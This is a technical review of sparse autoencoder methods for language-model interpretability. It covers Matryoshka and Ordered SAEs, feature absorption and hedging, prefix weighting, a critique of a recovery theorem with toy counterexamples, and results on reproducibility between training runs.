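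The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed activations better than the pruned SAE at every length. With only their first 16,384 latents, both still did better than an ordinary SAE of that size trained from scratch. At full length, the Matryoshka SAE closely matched the ordinary one. Peter and Søgaard concluded that it may be more efficient to train one large SAE and shorten it than to train several.

The two experiments differ in ways that may explain the conflict. Peter and Søgaard trained on 50 million tokens from an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, while Bussmann and colleagues used 500 million tokens for their main SAEs. A small SAE with so little training may be a weak baseline. The shortest prefix that Peter and Søgaard trained was a quarter of the dictionary, not a sixteenth, and they found that shortened dictionaries compare less well as more latents are removed. A 32,768-latent SAE pruned to 16,384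 latents outperformed both 65,536-latent dictionaries cut to the same size. Peter and Søgaard suggest that larger dictionaries split features among more latents, so each latent contributes less.

Pruning left the latents easier to interpret. Peter and Søgaard asked a language model to explain what each latent responds to, and then to predict its activations from the explanation. Within the Matryoshka SAE, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations rose from 0.57 for the outermost prefix to 0.74 for the innermost. The predictions were less accurate for the Matryoshka SAE than for the ordinary TopK SAE, whose latents do not change with pruning. In a similar test with a different scoring method, Bussmann and colleagues found Matryoshka and BatchTopK latents about equally interpretable.

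However, pruning cannot repair absorption. If the latent for female words does not fire on "Lily" in the full dictionary, it still does not after pruning. If pruning removes the Lily latent, the shortened dictionary also loses the female direction on that word. Unlike sorting, nested training can give the early latents different atoms and activations.

### A parent feature with two children

The earlier example with two data vectors showed that the best sparse dictionaries of different sizes need not be nested, unlike the best linear codes. This also affects the hierarchies that Matryoshka SAEs are supposed to protect.

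Suppose a parent feature has two children, such as "female name" with "Lily" and "Sue". When the parent is present, it occurs with only the first child 40% of the time, with only the second 40% of the time, and alone 20% of the time. The three features have perpendicular directions $p$, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and each has strength 1 whenever it is present. The calculation below ignores the bias and averages over inputs that contain the parent.

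The inputs are therefore $p+c_1$, $p+c_2$ and $p$, with an average squared length of $0.8\times2+0.2\times1=1.8$. A unit-length atom $d$ reconstructs an input $x$ best with the activation $d\cdot x$, which reduces the squared error by $(d\cdot x)^2$. If the atom is the parent direction, this reduction is 1 on every input and the average error is 0.80.

Now let the atom have a component $a$ along the parent and $b$ along each child, with $a^2+2b^2=1$. The average reduction is

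$$0.8\,(a+b)^2+0.2\,a^2 .$$

It is largest at $a\approx0.86$ and $b\approx0.36$, where it equals 1.34 and the error is only 0.46. These components are also the atom's cosines with the three features. The best single atom is therefore the data's first principal direction, computed without subtracting the mean, rather than the parent feature. *HiPACE* (2026) makes a similar point about a related model of parent and child features, in which a one-atom prefix matches the parent only under an additional assumption, such as centred data or some form of symmetry.

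Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, called this mixing *hedging* and found it in trained SAEs. In one experiment, they trained an SAE with a single latent on data containing a parent feature and a child feature that accompanied it 20% of the time. The child's component in the atom was about a quarter of the parent's, close to the 0.24 that the same calculation as above gives. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because the child never appears without the parent and including it therefore does not make the latent activate more often.

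They also looked for hedging in SAEs trained on language models, where nobody knows the true features. If an old latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, giving the feature a latent should remove that part from the old one. They added 64 latents to finished SAEs, continued training, and measured how much further the old atoms had moved along the new ones than along random directions. The effect was much stronger in small dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536. In a separate test with one added latent, the new latent responded to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent whose atom lost the most in the new atom's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link stylesheets.

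The early prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE are small dictionaries, so they are prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues conclude that nested training reduces absorption but increases hedging.

### What the nested loss prefers

The example extends to a dictionary of three latents, trained on the one-latent prefix and the full dictionary. The table compares four solutions.

| Dictionary | Active latents per input | Error with the first latent only | Error with all three | Sum |
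|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing | 1 | 1.600 | 0 | 1.600 |
| True features | 1.8 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.800 |
| Best first atom, then the children | 1.8 | 0.460 | 0.053 | 0.513 |
| Both errors minimised together | 1.8 | 0.465 | 0.042 | 0.507 |

The absorbing dictionary has one latent for the parent alone and one for each parent-child pair. It reconstructs every input with a single active latent, which makes it the best choice for an ordinary SAE. But its first latent is inactive on the 80% of inputs that contain a child. Its prefix loss is therefore twice that of the true features, so the nested loss discourages absorption, as intended.

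The same loss is also lower with a mixed first atom than with the true parent. In the last two rows, each child latent supplies whatever the first latent leaves out on inputs with that child. A small error remains when the parent occurs alone, because the first latent then adds some of both children and no other latent removes it. This error is much smaller than the reduction in error from the mixed atom at length one.

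The mixed atom also changes the child latents. In the third row, the first latent adds some of both children to every input, so the latent for one child has to subtract the other. The child latent's atom has a cosine of 0.78 with its own child, −0.62 with the other child and −0.07 with the parent. The first latent's activation is 1.22 when a child is present and 0.86 when the parent is alone.

Nabeshima's experiments with artificial features showed the same pattern. The parents' atoms had small positive cosines with the child features, and the children's atoms had negative cosines with one another and very small negative ones with the parent feature. Parent latents also tended to activate more strongly when a child was present. Training on every prefix length at every step did not remove the mixing, so training on too few lengths did not cause it. The mixing lowers squared error at any length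 that includes the parent but not its children.

In real models, absorption can reduce parent activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption that switches a parent off entirely, but not "soft" absorption, in which stronger activations of a child go with weaker activations of its parent. *SAE++* (2026) uses a simplified linear model with perpendicular atoms to examine a different problem with shared prefixes. Longer prefixes contain all the atoms of shorter ones, so they inherit any mismatch between the early atoms and meaningful concepts.

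### Fitting the groups one after another

PCA gives the same components whether they are fitted together or one at a time, but the last two rows of the table show that sparse dictionaries do not. Fitting the first latent alone gives it cosines of 0.86 with the parent and 0.36 with each child. When it is trained both alone and as part of the full dictionary, the cosines are 0.89 and 0.33. The latent moves towards the parent because this reduces the error that the other latents cannot correct.

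Bussmann and colleagues made a similar comparison on Gemma 2 2B. In the standard version, the losses of longer prefixes also train the early latents. In a *stop-gradient* version, they blocked the effect of these losses on earlier latents, so each group learned only to reduce the error left by the groups before it. If nested training behaved like PCA, the two versions should have given similar results.

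The stop-gradient version had less absorption when few latents were active, but it was worse at preserving Gemma's predictions, classifying inputs from a few latents, and separating correlated concepts. Nabeshima had also tried blocking these gradients and found that it made the later latents much less interpretable.

Hedging may explain this pattern. Training a group without regard to later latents doesn't push it to leave gaps for them to fill, so it absorbs less. But training does push it strongly to include pieces of features that it has no room to represent separately. Chanin and colleagues saw this in an artificial example with one parent feature and three child features. Blocking the later gradients removed absorption from the parent latent but left it with components of all three children.

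### Weights on the prefixes

Unlike in a linear autoencoder, the weights on the prefix losses affect the optimum. In the example with two children, reducing the weight on the one-latent prefix to a quarter of the weight on the full dictionary changes the first atom's cosines to 0.94 with the parent and 0.24 with each child. A smaller weight thus reduces hedging but also weakens protection against absorption.

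Chanin and colleagues used this trade-off to improve the method. Hedging adds a positive amount of each child to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption adds a negative amount, so the right weight on the one-latent prefix can make the two cancel. In their example with three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 gave almost exactly the true features. When the children had different frequencies (2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences), no single weight worked for all of them. At the best weight, 0.17, the parent latent's encoder still had a small positive amount of the most common child and a small negative amount of the rarest.

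Chanin and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, giving each prefix a fixed fraction of the weight of the next longer one. A fraction of 1 gives the standard Matryoshka SAE and a fraction of 0 gives an ordinary SAE. Over ten training runs per setting, a fraction of about 0.75 (weights of 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1) did better than either at isolating concepts, avoiding feature splitting, and classifying inputs from a few latents. Higher fractions did better on a test that removes misleading correlations. That test should measure much the same thing as the test of isolating concepts, and Chanin and colleagues could not fully explain the difference.

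Bussmann and colleagues compared equal weights with weights proportional to the number of latents that each prefix adds. With their five groups, the proportional weights are 1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 17/32, so each is about half of the next. After 200 million training tokens, the proportional weights brought Gemma's predictions close to those with a BatchTopK SAE, but increased absorption and made it harder to remove misleading correlations. Bussmann and colleagues recommended equal weights, but they tested nothing between the two schemes, so their result is compatible with a best fraction near 0.75.

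### The number and choice of prefix lengths

Bussmann and colleagues also varied the number of groups. With three groups instead of five, the SAE preserved Gemma's predictions better but had more absorption. With ten, it had slightly less absorption, but the predictions were significantly worse and the latents less interpretable. They chose five as a compromise.

This comparison changed the length of the shortest prefix as well as the number of groups. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the shortest prefix had 8,192 latents with three groups, 2,048 with five and 384 with ten. A shorter first prefix pushes the early latents to be more general and makes them more prone to hedging. The differences could therefore come from either the extra groups or the shorter first prefix.

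Random prefix lengths separate more pairs of latents than fixed ones. But in tests with about 16,000 latents, Bussmann and colleagues found that random lengths performed similarly to fixed ones, with slightly lower scores on two measures. They used fixed lengths in their main experiments, partly because random lengths complicate training on several processors. Random lengths also do little to separate neighbouring latents, because a random cut seldom falls exactly between them. Nabeshima suspected that absorption could persist in such pairs when the parent occurs about as often with the child as without it.

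Peter and Søgaard preferred to sample each length uniformly, and found that this gave better reconstructions than using three fixed lengths. Average squared activation declined gradually along the dictionary trained with sampled lengths, but in three distinct steps along the one trained with fixed lengths. They disagreed with Bussmann and colleagues partly because they wanted good reconstructions at many lengths, including some between the fixed ones, whereas Bussmann and colleagues scored the complete dictionary.

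With fixed prefix lengths, any two latents in the same group can still swap places without changing the loss. The nested loss also doesn't ensure that a group contains the same latents in every training run. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the early latents are general and useful, but the features they represent can differ between runs.

### Matryoshka training in released dictionaries

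Google DeepMind adopted Matryoshka training for *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a large public collection of SAEs. The collection covers every layer of the Gemma 3 language models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and its dictionaries have between about 16,000 and one million latents. The SAEs also use an activation function called JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero if it falls below a threshold learned for that latent.

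In SAEs for the one-billion-parameter model, training ordered the latents only loosely by frequency, with early latents activating much more often than late ones. The loss would not be expected to produce a strict frequency order, since a latent's contribution depends on both how often it activates and how much it reduces the error when it does.

Dictionaries that cover several layers at once take a lot of compute to train from scratch, so McDougall and colleagues also used the prefixes of the single-layer SAEs as a starting point. Simply joining the prefixes produced many duplicates, because the same concept often had an early latent in several layers. To avoid this, they went through the layers in order and skipped latents that closely resembled ones they had already chosen.

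Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page states that Matryoshka training helps SAEs find more useful concepts and resolves flaws, but the technical report lists whether the method helps with feature splitting as an open problem.

Other researchers now use Matryoshka SAEs as standard tools. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for all the figures in its main text. *Mind the Tail* (2026) trains SAEs with three different activation functions on 100 million activations from an image model, and every SAE has ten nested prefixes.

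## Strictly ordered sparse dictionaries and their recovery theorem, 2025 to 2026

Latents in the same group of a Matryoshka SAE can swap places without changing the loss, so a few groups constrain the order only weakly. A dictionary of 65,536 latents has about $10^{287{,}000}$ arrangements. With the five fixed groups of Bussmann and colleagues, about $10^{252{,}000}$ of them share the same loss, so the grouping reduces the exponent by only 12%.

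Wang and colleagues tried to remove the rest with the Ordered SAE, which ends a prefix at every latent, as nested dropout does. Their aim was reproducibility. If a second training run gave the same latents in the same places, researchers would not have to interpret each new dictionary from scratch. The loss is

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{K} p(\ell)\,\big\|X-D\,\Lambda_\ell\,\mathrm{Top}_m(Z)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $X$ holds the data, $Z$ the codes and $D$ the $K$ atoms. $\mathrm{Top}_m$ keeps the $m$ largest activations on each input, $\Lambda_\ell$ sets everything after the first $\ell$ latents to zero, and the prefix distribution $p$ has full support. (The formula in the paper stops at $m$ instead of $K$, but the proof needs $K$.)

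As in a Matryoshka SAE with BatchTopK, the method chooses the active latents before truncating the code, so an input whose active latents all come late has an empty code at short lengths. The full sum also takes less computation than it appears to, because the reconstruction changes only when the prefix reaches one of these chosen latents. An input with 80 active latents out of 4,096 therefore has at most 81 different reconstructions. Even so, Wang and colleagues list the extra computation among the method's limitations.

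### The recovery theorem

The PCA theorems for nested dropout do not cover dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. Wang and colleagues relied instead on a uniqueness result from sparse coding, based on a quantity called *spark*. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero without all the weights being zero. Three atoms in a plane, no two of them parallel, have a spark of 3.

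Suppose two different codes, each with at most $m$ active latents, produced the same vector. Subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most $2m$ atoms that equals zero. If the spark is greater than $2m$, no such sum exists, so no vector has more than one such code. Five active latents require a spark greater than 10, and random atoms in 80 dimensions almost certainly have a spark of 81.

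Theorem 3.1 assumes that a true dictionary $D^*$ with a spark above $2m$ generated the data, and that each input combines at most $m$ atoms with non-negative activations. It numbers the atoms by frequency, with atom 1 active on the most inputs. The theorem states that every global minimum of the nested loss recovers $D^*$ exactly, with its atoms in that order, along with the true activations.

The proof begins with a lemma that any minimum of the nested loss also minimises the error of the full dictionary. That error is then zero, and the uniqueness result gives the true atoms in some order. Finally, the proof uses frequency to determine their order.

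The middle step of this argument needs varied data, a condition that the theorem omits. A high spark makes the code unique when the dictionary is known, but it isn't enough to identify an unknown dictionary. For example, if two atoms always occur together at equal strength, a single atom along their sum can replace both. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the uniqueness result that states how many well-chosen inputs are enough. For 100 atoms with five active at a time, the number is about $2.8\times10^{16}$, though far fewer may be enough in practice.

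Small examples show more serious problems with the lemma and the appeal to frequency. No revision had corrected these problems by January 2026, when the preprint, publicly listed as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, still had only its original version of 1 December 2025.

### One merged atom can beat two true ones

In one example, two true atoms have length one and are 40° apart. Each input is one of the two, with equal probability, and only one latent may be active. Two atoms at this angle are linearly independent, so the spark condition holds.

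| Dictionary | Error with the first latent only | Error with both | Nested loss, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two true atoms | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One merged atom, second latent unused | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.117 |

With the true atoms, half of the inputs get no reconstruction at length one. The merged atom lies midway between the two true atoms, 20° from every input, so its error is $\sin^2 20° = 0.117$ at both lengths. It never reconstructs an input exactly, but its nested loss is lower, so the theorem fails here. The example does not require the atoms to be equally frequent. If the first atom accounts for 60% of the inputs, the losses are 0.20 for the true atoms and 0.112 for the best merged one.

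With a weight of $w$ on the first prefix, the true atoms have a loss of $0.5w$ and the merged atom still has a loss of 0.117, so the merged atom has the lower loss whenever $w$ exceeds 0.23. For an angle $\theta$ between the atoms, the threshold is $1-\cos\theta$, which is 0.06 at 20° and 0.5 at 60°, and reaches 1 only when the atoms are perpendicular. Full support does not rule out the merged atom, because it requires only that $w$ lie strictly between 0 and 1. The spark condition does not rule it out either, because atoms one degree apart satisfy it just as perpendicular ones do.

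The lemma's proof rules out an unused last atom on the grounds that removing it would strictly lower the nested loss unless the error were already zero. But removing an unused atom changes no reconstruction, so the loss stays the same. Using the spare latent does not make the lemma hold either. If it takes over one of the two kinds of input, the first latent can no longer be active on those inputs, and the error at length one rises by more than the error at length two falls.

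The proof has another gap when the last atom is in use. It assumes that shifting this atom slightly in some direction would reduce the remaining error. When the error is at a minimum, no such direction exists, because the atom already fits its inputs as well as it can.

In a long dictionary, the relevant weight is the share of prefixes containing the first atom that stop before the second. Two equally common atoms can be adjacent in the list, so few prefixes separate them and they are fairly unlikely to merge. Merging is more likely when a rare atom resembles a common one but would come much later in the list.

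### Atoms that are active together

Perpendicular atoms do not merge in this way, but they can still mix when an input contains more than one of them. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular atoms of length one, let the inputs be $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ in equal numbers, and allow two active latents. Now tilt the first atom from $a$ towards $b$ by an angle $\varphi$ and leave the activations at their true values. The average errors at the two lengths are

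$$L_1=\frac{6-4\cos\varphi-2\sin\varphi}{3},\qquad L_2=\frac{4-4\cos\varphi}{3}.$$

With a weight of $w$ on the first prefix, the nested loss is lowest at a tilt $\varphi$ with $\tan\varphi = w/2$. With equal weights, this tilt is 14° and reduces the loss from 0.333 to 0.292. The best tilt is zero only if $w = 0$, so in this example no full-support distribution makes the true dictionary a minimum.

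A small tilt lowers the error of the short prefix in proportion to the angle, but raises the error of the full dictionary only in proportion to the angle's square. The parent latent in the previous section picked up parts of its children for the same reason. Overlapping non-negative activations are enough to cause this, even without a hierarchy. They occur in the toy data of Wang and colleagues, where every input has five active atoms, so the true dictionary is generally not a minimum of the nested loss on those data either.

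### The order follows energy, not frequency

Suppose two perpendicular atoms are never active together. Atom A is active on 60% of the inputs with strength 1, and atom B on the other 40% with strength 3. According to the theorem, A comes first because it is more frequent. But with A first, the length-one prefix cannot reconstruct the inputs where B is active, so its expected squared error is $0.4\times 3^2=3.6$. With B first, the error is $0.6\times 1^2=0.6$. Both orders have zero error at length two, so with equal weights the nested losses are 1.8 with A first and 0.3 with B first. Putting the rarer atom first gives the lower loss under any full-support distribution over prefix lengths.

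The telescoped formula for nested dropout predicts this, because an atom's gain here is its energy, which is its frequency multiplied by its average squared strength. The last step of the theorem's proof assumes that the learned atoms appear in order of frequency, which is what it has to prove.

A reader had raised a similar objection soon after Nabeshima released a Matryoshka SAE in 2024. If a parent feature occurs on 30% of inputs with strength 2 and its child on 15% with strength 10, their energies are 1.2 and 15. The reader expected the SAE to learn the child first and merge the parent into it, which would bring back absorption. Nested training protects a general latent only if it comes before the specific one, and ordering latents by energy does not guarantee this.

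A narrower version of the theorem holds when the atoms are perpendicular, only one is active per input, and their energies all differ. The atoms are then the principal directions of the data, computed without subtracting the mean. The best approximations of different lengths are again nested, and any full-support distribution recovers the atoms in order of energy. This is the PCA theorem in another form, and it does not extend to dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions.

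The theorem would have had limited practical value even if it were correct. Under its conditions, an ordinary TopK SAE already finds the true atoms in an arbitrary order, and a researcher can then sort them by how often they activate. An ordered loss is worth using only if it also improves the atoms, which has to be tested experimentally.

### Recovery in toy models

Wang and colleagues measured stability and orderedness. Stability is the average cosine similarity between the atoms of two dictionaries after the best one-to-one matching. Orderedness is the rank correlation between the positions of the matched atoms. Both equal 1 for identical dictionaries.

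Their main toy model has 100 random atoms in 80 dimensions. Each of the 100,000 inputs contains five atoms, and an atom's chance of being included falls roughly as a power law in its rank. They trained each kind of SAE ten times. The Ordered SAEs used unit sweeping, Rippel and colleagues' remedy for late units that receive too little training signal. Training also began with all latents active and gradually reduced the number to five.

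| SAE | Stability between runs | Stability to the truth | Orderedness to the truth | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed prefixes | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random prefixes | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

The Ordered SAE does far better on every measure, but the last column suggests that the comparison was uneven. An ordinary TopK SAE could represent the Ordered SAE's solution exactly, and its loss is only the reconstruction error. Its error is three and a half times as large, so its training stopped well short of the optimum. Wang and colleagues also found this result surprising. The table therefore shows that the ordered loss, with its training schedule, made this problem easier to optimise, not that the other objectives have worse optima.

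The fixed-prefix SAE scored only 0.12 on orderedness, and this must be mostly because it failed to recover atoms or put them in the wrong group. The order of atoms within groups cannot explain a score this low. If each group held the right atoms in random order, orderedness would still be 0.96 with five equal groups and about 0.83 with groups that double in size, like those of Bussmann and colleagues.

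Runs of the three baselines agreed with one another more than with the truth, so they shared some of the same mistakes. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary is correct. Runs of the Ordered SAEs agreed with the truth more than with one another, which is consistent with independent errors. If two runs each have a cosine of 0.81 with the truth and their errors point in unrelated directions, their cosine with each other should be about $0.81^2 = 0.66$, as in the table.

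The toy model cannot show whether the loss orders atoms by frequency or by energy, because all the atoms draw their strengths from the same distribution, which makes the two orders identical.

Wang and colleagues also ran a better-controlled comparison on a smaller toy model from Song and colleagues, with 32 atoms in 16 dimensions and three active at a time. When all atoms were about equally common, the TopK, Matryoshka and Ordered SAEs all reached a stability of about 0.9 relative to the true atoms. The Ordered SAE still had the best orderedness, at about 0.5, but now had a higher reconstruction error than the TopK SAE. Its advantage in recovering atoms therefore disappears when the baselines train properly.

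They also proposed an error measure that weights every true atom equally, however rare. This measure tracked stability much more closely than the usual squared error, which hardly changes when an SAE misses a rare atom.

### Gemma 2 and Pythia

No true dictionary is available for language models, so Wang and colleagues compared runs with one another. They trained nine SAEs of each kind on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with 4,096 latents and about 80 active at a time. The Ordered SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse, so they compared checkpoints with similar losses. They left out unit sweeping this time.

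The Ordered SAEs reached an orderedness of almost 0.8. The Matryoshka SAE with fixed prefixes had an orderedness close to zero within the first 128 latents, as one would expect, since those latents formed a single group. Over longer prefixes, its orderedness was around 0.5.

The early latents of the Ordered SAEs were more stable than those of the Matryoshka SAEs with random prefixes, but this advantage ended somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048 latents. Over the whole dictionary, the Ordered SAEs were less stable than both Matryoshka versions.

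Two dictionaries can have high orderedness and low stability, because orderedness depends on the positions of matched atoms, not on how similar the atoms are. Suppose the first 40% of two dictionaries match in perfect order and the rest match at random among themselves. The orderedness is then $1-0.6^3 = 0.78$, even though 60% of the latents have no reproducible order.

The results on Pythia-70M, a much smaller language model, were similar but weaker. Wang and colleagues trained five SAEs of each kind on activations from one text collection, the Pile, and five on activations from another, Dolma. The Ordered SAEs again had the highest orderedness beyond the first 128 latents. They were more stable than the random-prefix SAEs only up to about that point, and less stable than the fixed-prefix ones. Orderedness and stability were both 0.1 to 0.2 lower when the two SAEs being compared were trained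 on different collections.

Two Ordered SAEs that started from the same random seed but trained on different text collections had an orderedness of nearly 1 and a stability of 0.8 over the full dictionary. These scores are much less impressive than they look, probably because the late latents barely moved during training. SAEs with the same seed start out identical, so latents that stay near their initial values still match at the end, in the same positions. Wang and colleagues suggest this explanation and support it by comparing trained SAEs with their own starting points. Over the full dictionary, the Ordered SAEs' orderedness relative to the start hardly changed, while that of the random-prefix SAEs fell substantially.

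This is the same starvation problem as in nested dropout. It also helps explain why late latents have low stability across seeds, since two latents near unrelated random starting points have little in common.

Wang and colleagues tested whether small dictionaries were missing something by inserting latents from SAEs with 65,536 latents into SAEs of the same kind with 4,096, and checking whether the reconstruction improved. It improved for 74% of the latents from an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, 53% from a random-prefix Matryoshka SAE and 34% from an Ordered SAE. They concluded that the small Ordered SAE was more complete. But a starved latent, which has hardly trained, would also fail to improve the reconstruction, so the lower percentage may instead reflect poorly trained latents in the large Ordered SAE.

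Other researchers have since used Ordered SAEs on language models that generate antibody sequences. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* reports that Ordered SAEs reliably identified latents that could steer the model's output, whereas a TopK latent could correlate strongly with a concept without controlling it. However, the Ordered SAEs' activation patterns were more complex and harder to interpret.

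### Stability without an order

Ordinary SAEs can be fairly reproducible if researchers choose the architecture and settings carefully. Song and colleagues argue that papers on SAEs should routinely report agreement between runs. Their measure is the same as stability except that it ignores the signs of the cosines. In a toy model with 16 atoms in eight dimensions and three active at a time, TopK SAEs reached 0.97 agreement with the true atoms, compared with 0.63 for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty.

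An earlier version of *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* reports results for Pythia-160M, using SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on 500 million tokens and the settings that gave the best agreement between runs. TopK SAEs reached an agreement of about 0.80. TopK and BatchTopK did best among seven designs, one of which was a Matryoshka SAE. The conference version (2026) keeps the 0.80 figure and describes the theory as applying to an idealised setting.

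The average combines very different values for common and rare latents. The 127 rarest latents, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51 to their counterparts in another run, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most common. An SAE that places common latents first should therefore be more stable at the front of its dictionary even without starvation, so latent frequency and starvation probably both contribute to the decline that Wang and colleagues measured.

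Song and colleagues also checked whether similar atoms have similar meanings. One language model wrote an explanation for each latent, and another rated how closely the explanations of matched latents agreed, from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 8.3 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs at about 0.1 or below.

Dictionary size also affects agreement. With twice as many latents as true features, the TopK SAEs matched the true features closely (0.95) but agreed less with one another (0.77), because several latents could stand for the same feature and each run selected different ones. With 80 latents for 800 features, both figures were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60. A strict order cannot solve either problem, because the runs contain different atoms.

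Changes to the training loss can make dictionaries more consistent between seeds without imposing an order. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that dictionaries trained on MNIST became much more consistent with an L2 penalty on the weights, combined with unit-length atoms and an encoder and decoder initialized with matching weights.

### Copying a stable core

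Martin-Linares and Ling, in *Iterative Distillation for Feature-Consistent Sparse Autoencoders*, took a more direct route to consistency by copying latents from one SAE to the next. Their distilled Matryoshka SAEs go through repeated cycles:

1. Train a Matryoshka SAE in which a small set of latents, the core, belongs to every prefix.
2. Score the latents in the core and the first group by how strongly they affect the language model's prediction of the next token.
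3. Keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total score.
4. Start a new SAE with this set as its core. Copy and freeze the core's encoder directions, and give everything else new random values.

They ran seven cycles on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents, starting from a Matryoshka SAE that other researchers had released. The cores from the last two cycles shared 197 latents, 0.3% of the dictionary. New SAEs built around these 197 scored better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks, including absorption, but their latents were much harder to explain when few could be active.

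A control experiment supports the claim that the core is useful. When the core consisted of random directions, training drove its activity almost to zero, whereas the distilled core stayed active. Each cycle inherits its core from the one before, so the shared encoder directions are the same by construction, and the experiment doesn't show that independent runs would discover the same 197 latents. The number of latents that survived also depended on the settings. Few carried over between cycles in shorter tests with 20 to 80 active latents, while the main experiment allowed 320.

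*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the preprint version of the paper, acknowledges that freezing a latent's encoder direction does not completely determine its behaviour. The latent's threshold and atom start afresh in every cycle, so it can activate more or less often and contribute something different to the reconstruction.

### Stable atoms with unstable codes

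All these comparisons concern atoms, but interpretability researchers mostly look at which latents are active on a given input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the atoms can be stable when the active latents are not. For some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder, there is another encoder that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. Researchers could therefore reach different conclusions about what an input contains from two runs with identical atoms.

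Nelson and colleagues also proved that two SAEs have nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign, if both reconstruct every input well, the atoms that are active together are close to perpendicular, and the data are varied enough. The requirement on the atoms is a relaxed form of the restricted isometry property, under which a reconstruction has nearly the same length as its code. They impose it only on combinations of atoms that occur in the data, so it can be measured and added to the training loss. Unlike spark, it accounts for how close atoms are to one another, so it can distinguish a pair 1° apart from a perpendicular pair.

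The experiments tested three successive changes to the TopK SAE. The first allows negative activations, the second adds a penalty based on the relaxed condition, and the third replaces the one-step encoder with a five-step one. On artificial data with 4,096 random atoms, the atoms TopK SAEs learned in different runs had a similarity of only 0.61, and all three changes together raised it to 0.999. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M and for DINOv2, an image model, with 4,096 latents and 40 active. Overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

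| SAE | Pythia, atoms | Pythia, overlap | DINOv2, atoms | DINOv2, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| With negative activations | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

The TopK figure of 0.81 for Pythia is close to that of Song and colleagues, but an overlap of 0.40 means that two runs share only about 23 of the 40 latents active on a typical token. Allowing negative activations raises this to about 31. The five-step encoder made the artificial problem almost perfectly reproducible. On both real models, however, it gave the least stable atoms and codes, although it had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues attribute this instability to the difficulty of optimising the encoder.

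The theorem of Nelson and colleagues does not fit well with a nested loss, even though it leaves the order of the latents free. It requires of the data that, for every atom, two inputs can share that atom and no other. A child feature that never occurs without its parent breaks this condition, because any two inputs that share the child also share the parent. The theorem therefore excludes hierarchies such as "Lily" and "female name", which Matryoshka SAEs are meant to represent.
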